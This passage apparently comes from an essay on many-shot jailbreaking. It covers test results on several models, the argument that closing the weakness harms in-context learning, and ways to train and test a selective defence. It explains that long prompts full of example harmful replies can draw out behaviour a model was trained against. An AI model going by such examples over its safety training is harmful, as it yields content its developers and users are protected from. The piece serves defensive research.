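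Independent many-shot tests from 2026 mostly cover older or open models. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Dai and Patel, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B resisted most attacks without any added defence, while attacks often succeeded against some small open models. It isn't clear whether the resistance comes from training or, for models behind a company's interface, from filters that outsiders can't see.

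### Must a fix harm in-context learning?

Anil and colleagues argue that it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging something useful. Harmful and harmless examples both produce power laws, and if the same circuits are responsible, weakening those circuits would affect both. They also cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if language models do Bayesian inference over their context, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour they are capable of.

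But training could close the route without damaging in-context learning, even if the two share a mechanism. A timetable assistant could learn the 24-hour format from examples in its prompt and still ignore examples of itself giving out recipes. It would need to learn that examples are good evidence about formats but no evidence about whether to give recipes, which means a likelihood ratio of 1 for the recipes, however many the prompt contained. Near misses should help to teach this distinction, since they show the model where the exception ends.

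Anil and colleagues' results hint that training can flatten a slope selectively. After enough fine-tuning, examples of harmless replies no longer made such replies more likely, although harmful examples still had their usual effect. This is not quite the selectivity a defence needs. The model had probably just become so inclined to give harmless replies that further examples added no information.

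Ackerman and Panickssery provide the best direct evidence against the argument, since their model ignored 48 harmful examples and still solved the number puzzle. But the puzzle was an easy case, because it resembled the number sequences in the training data and nothing in the model's earlier training conflicted with the answer. In-context learning is also useful for overriding a model's habits, for instance when a company wants blunt replies from a normally polite model. Training a model to resist examples of insults could plausibly make it worse at this.

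There is some precedent for this kind of damage. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with PaLM, instruction tuning made the model better at learning labels with no prior meaning, but less likely to follow examples that reversed the meaning of familiar labels. A test that used only arbitrary labels would have missed that loss. A fairer test of a defence would measure performance on tasks with swapped labels and harmless changes of style, before and after training, using prompts several times longer than any in the training data. If those abilities survived and the slope for harmful requests stayed flat, the argument that closing the route must damage in-context learning would be much weaker.
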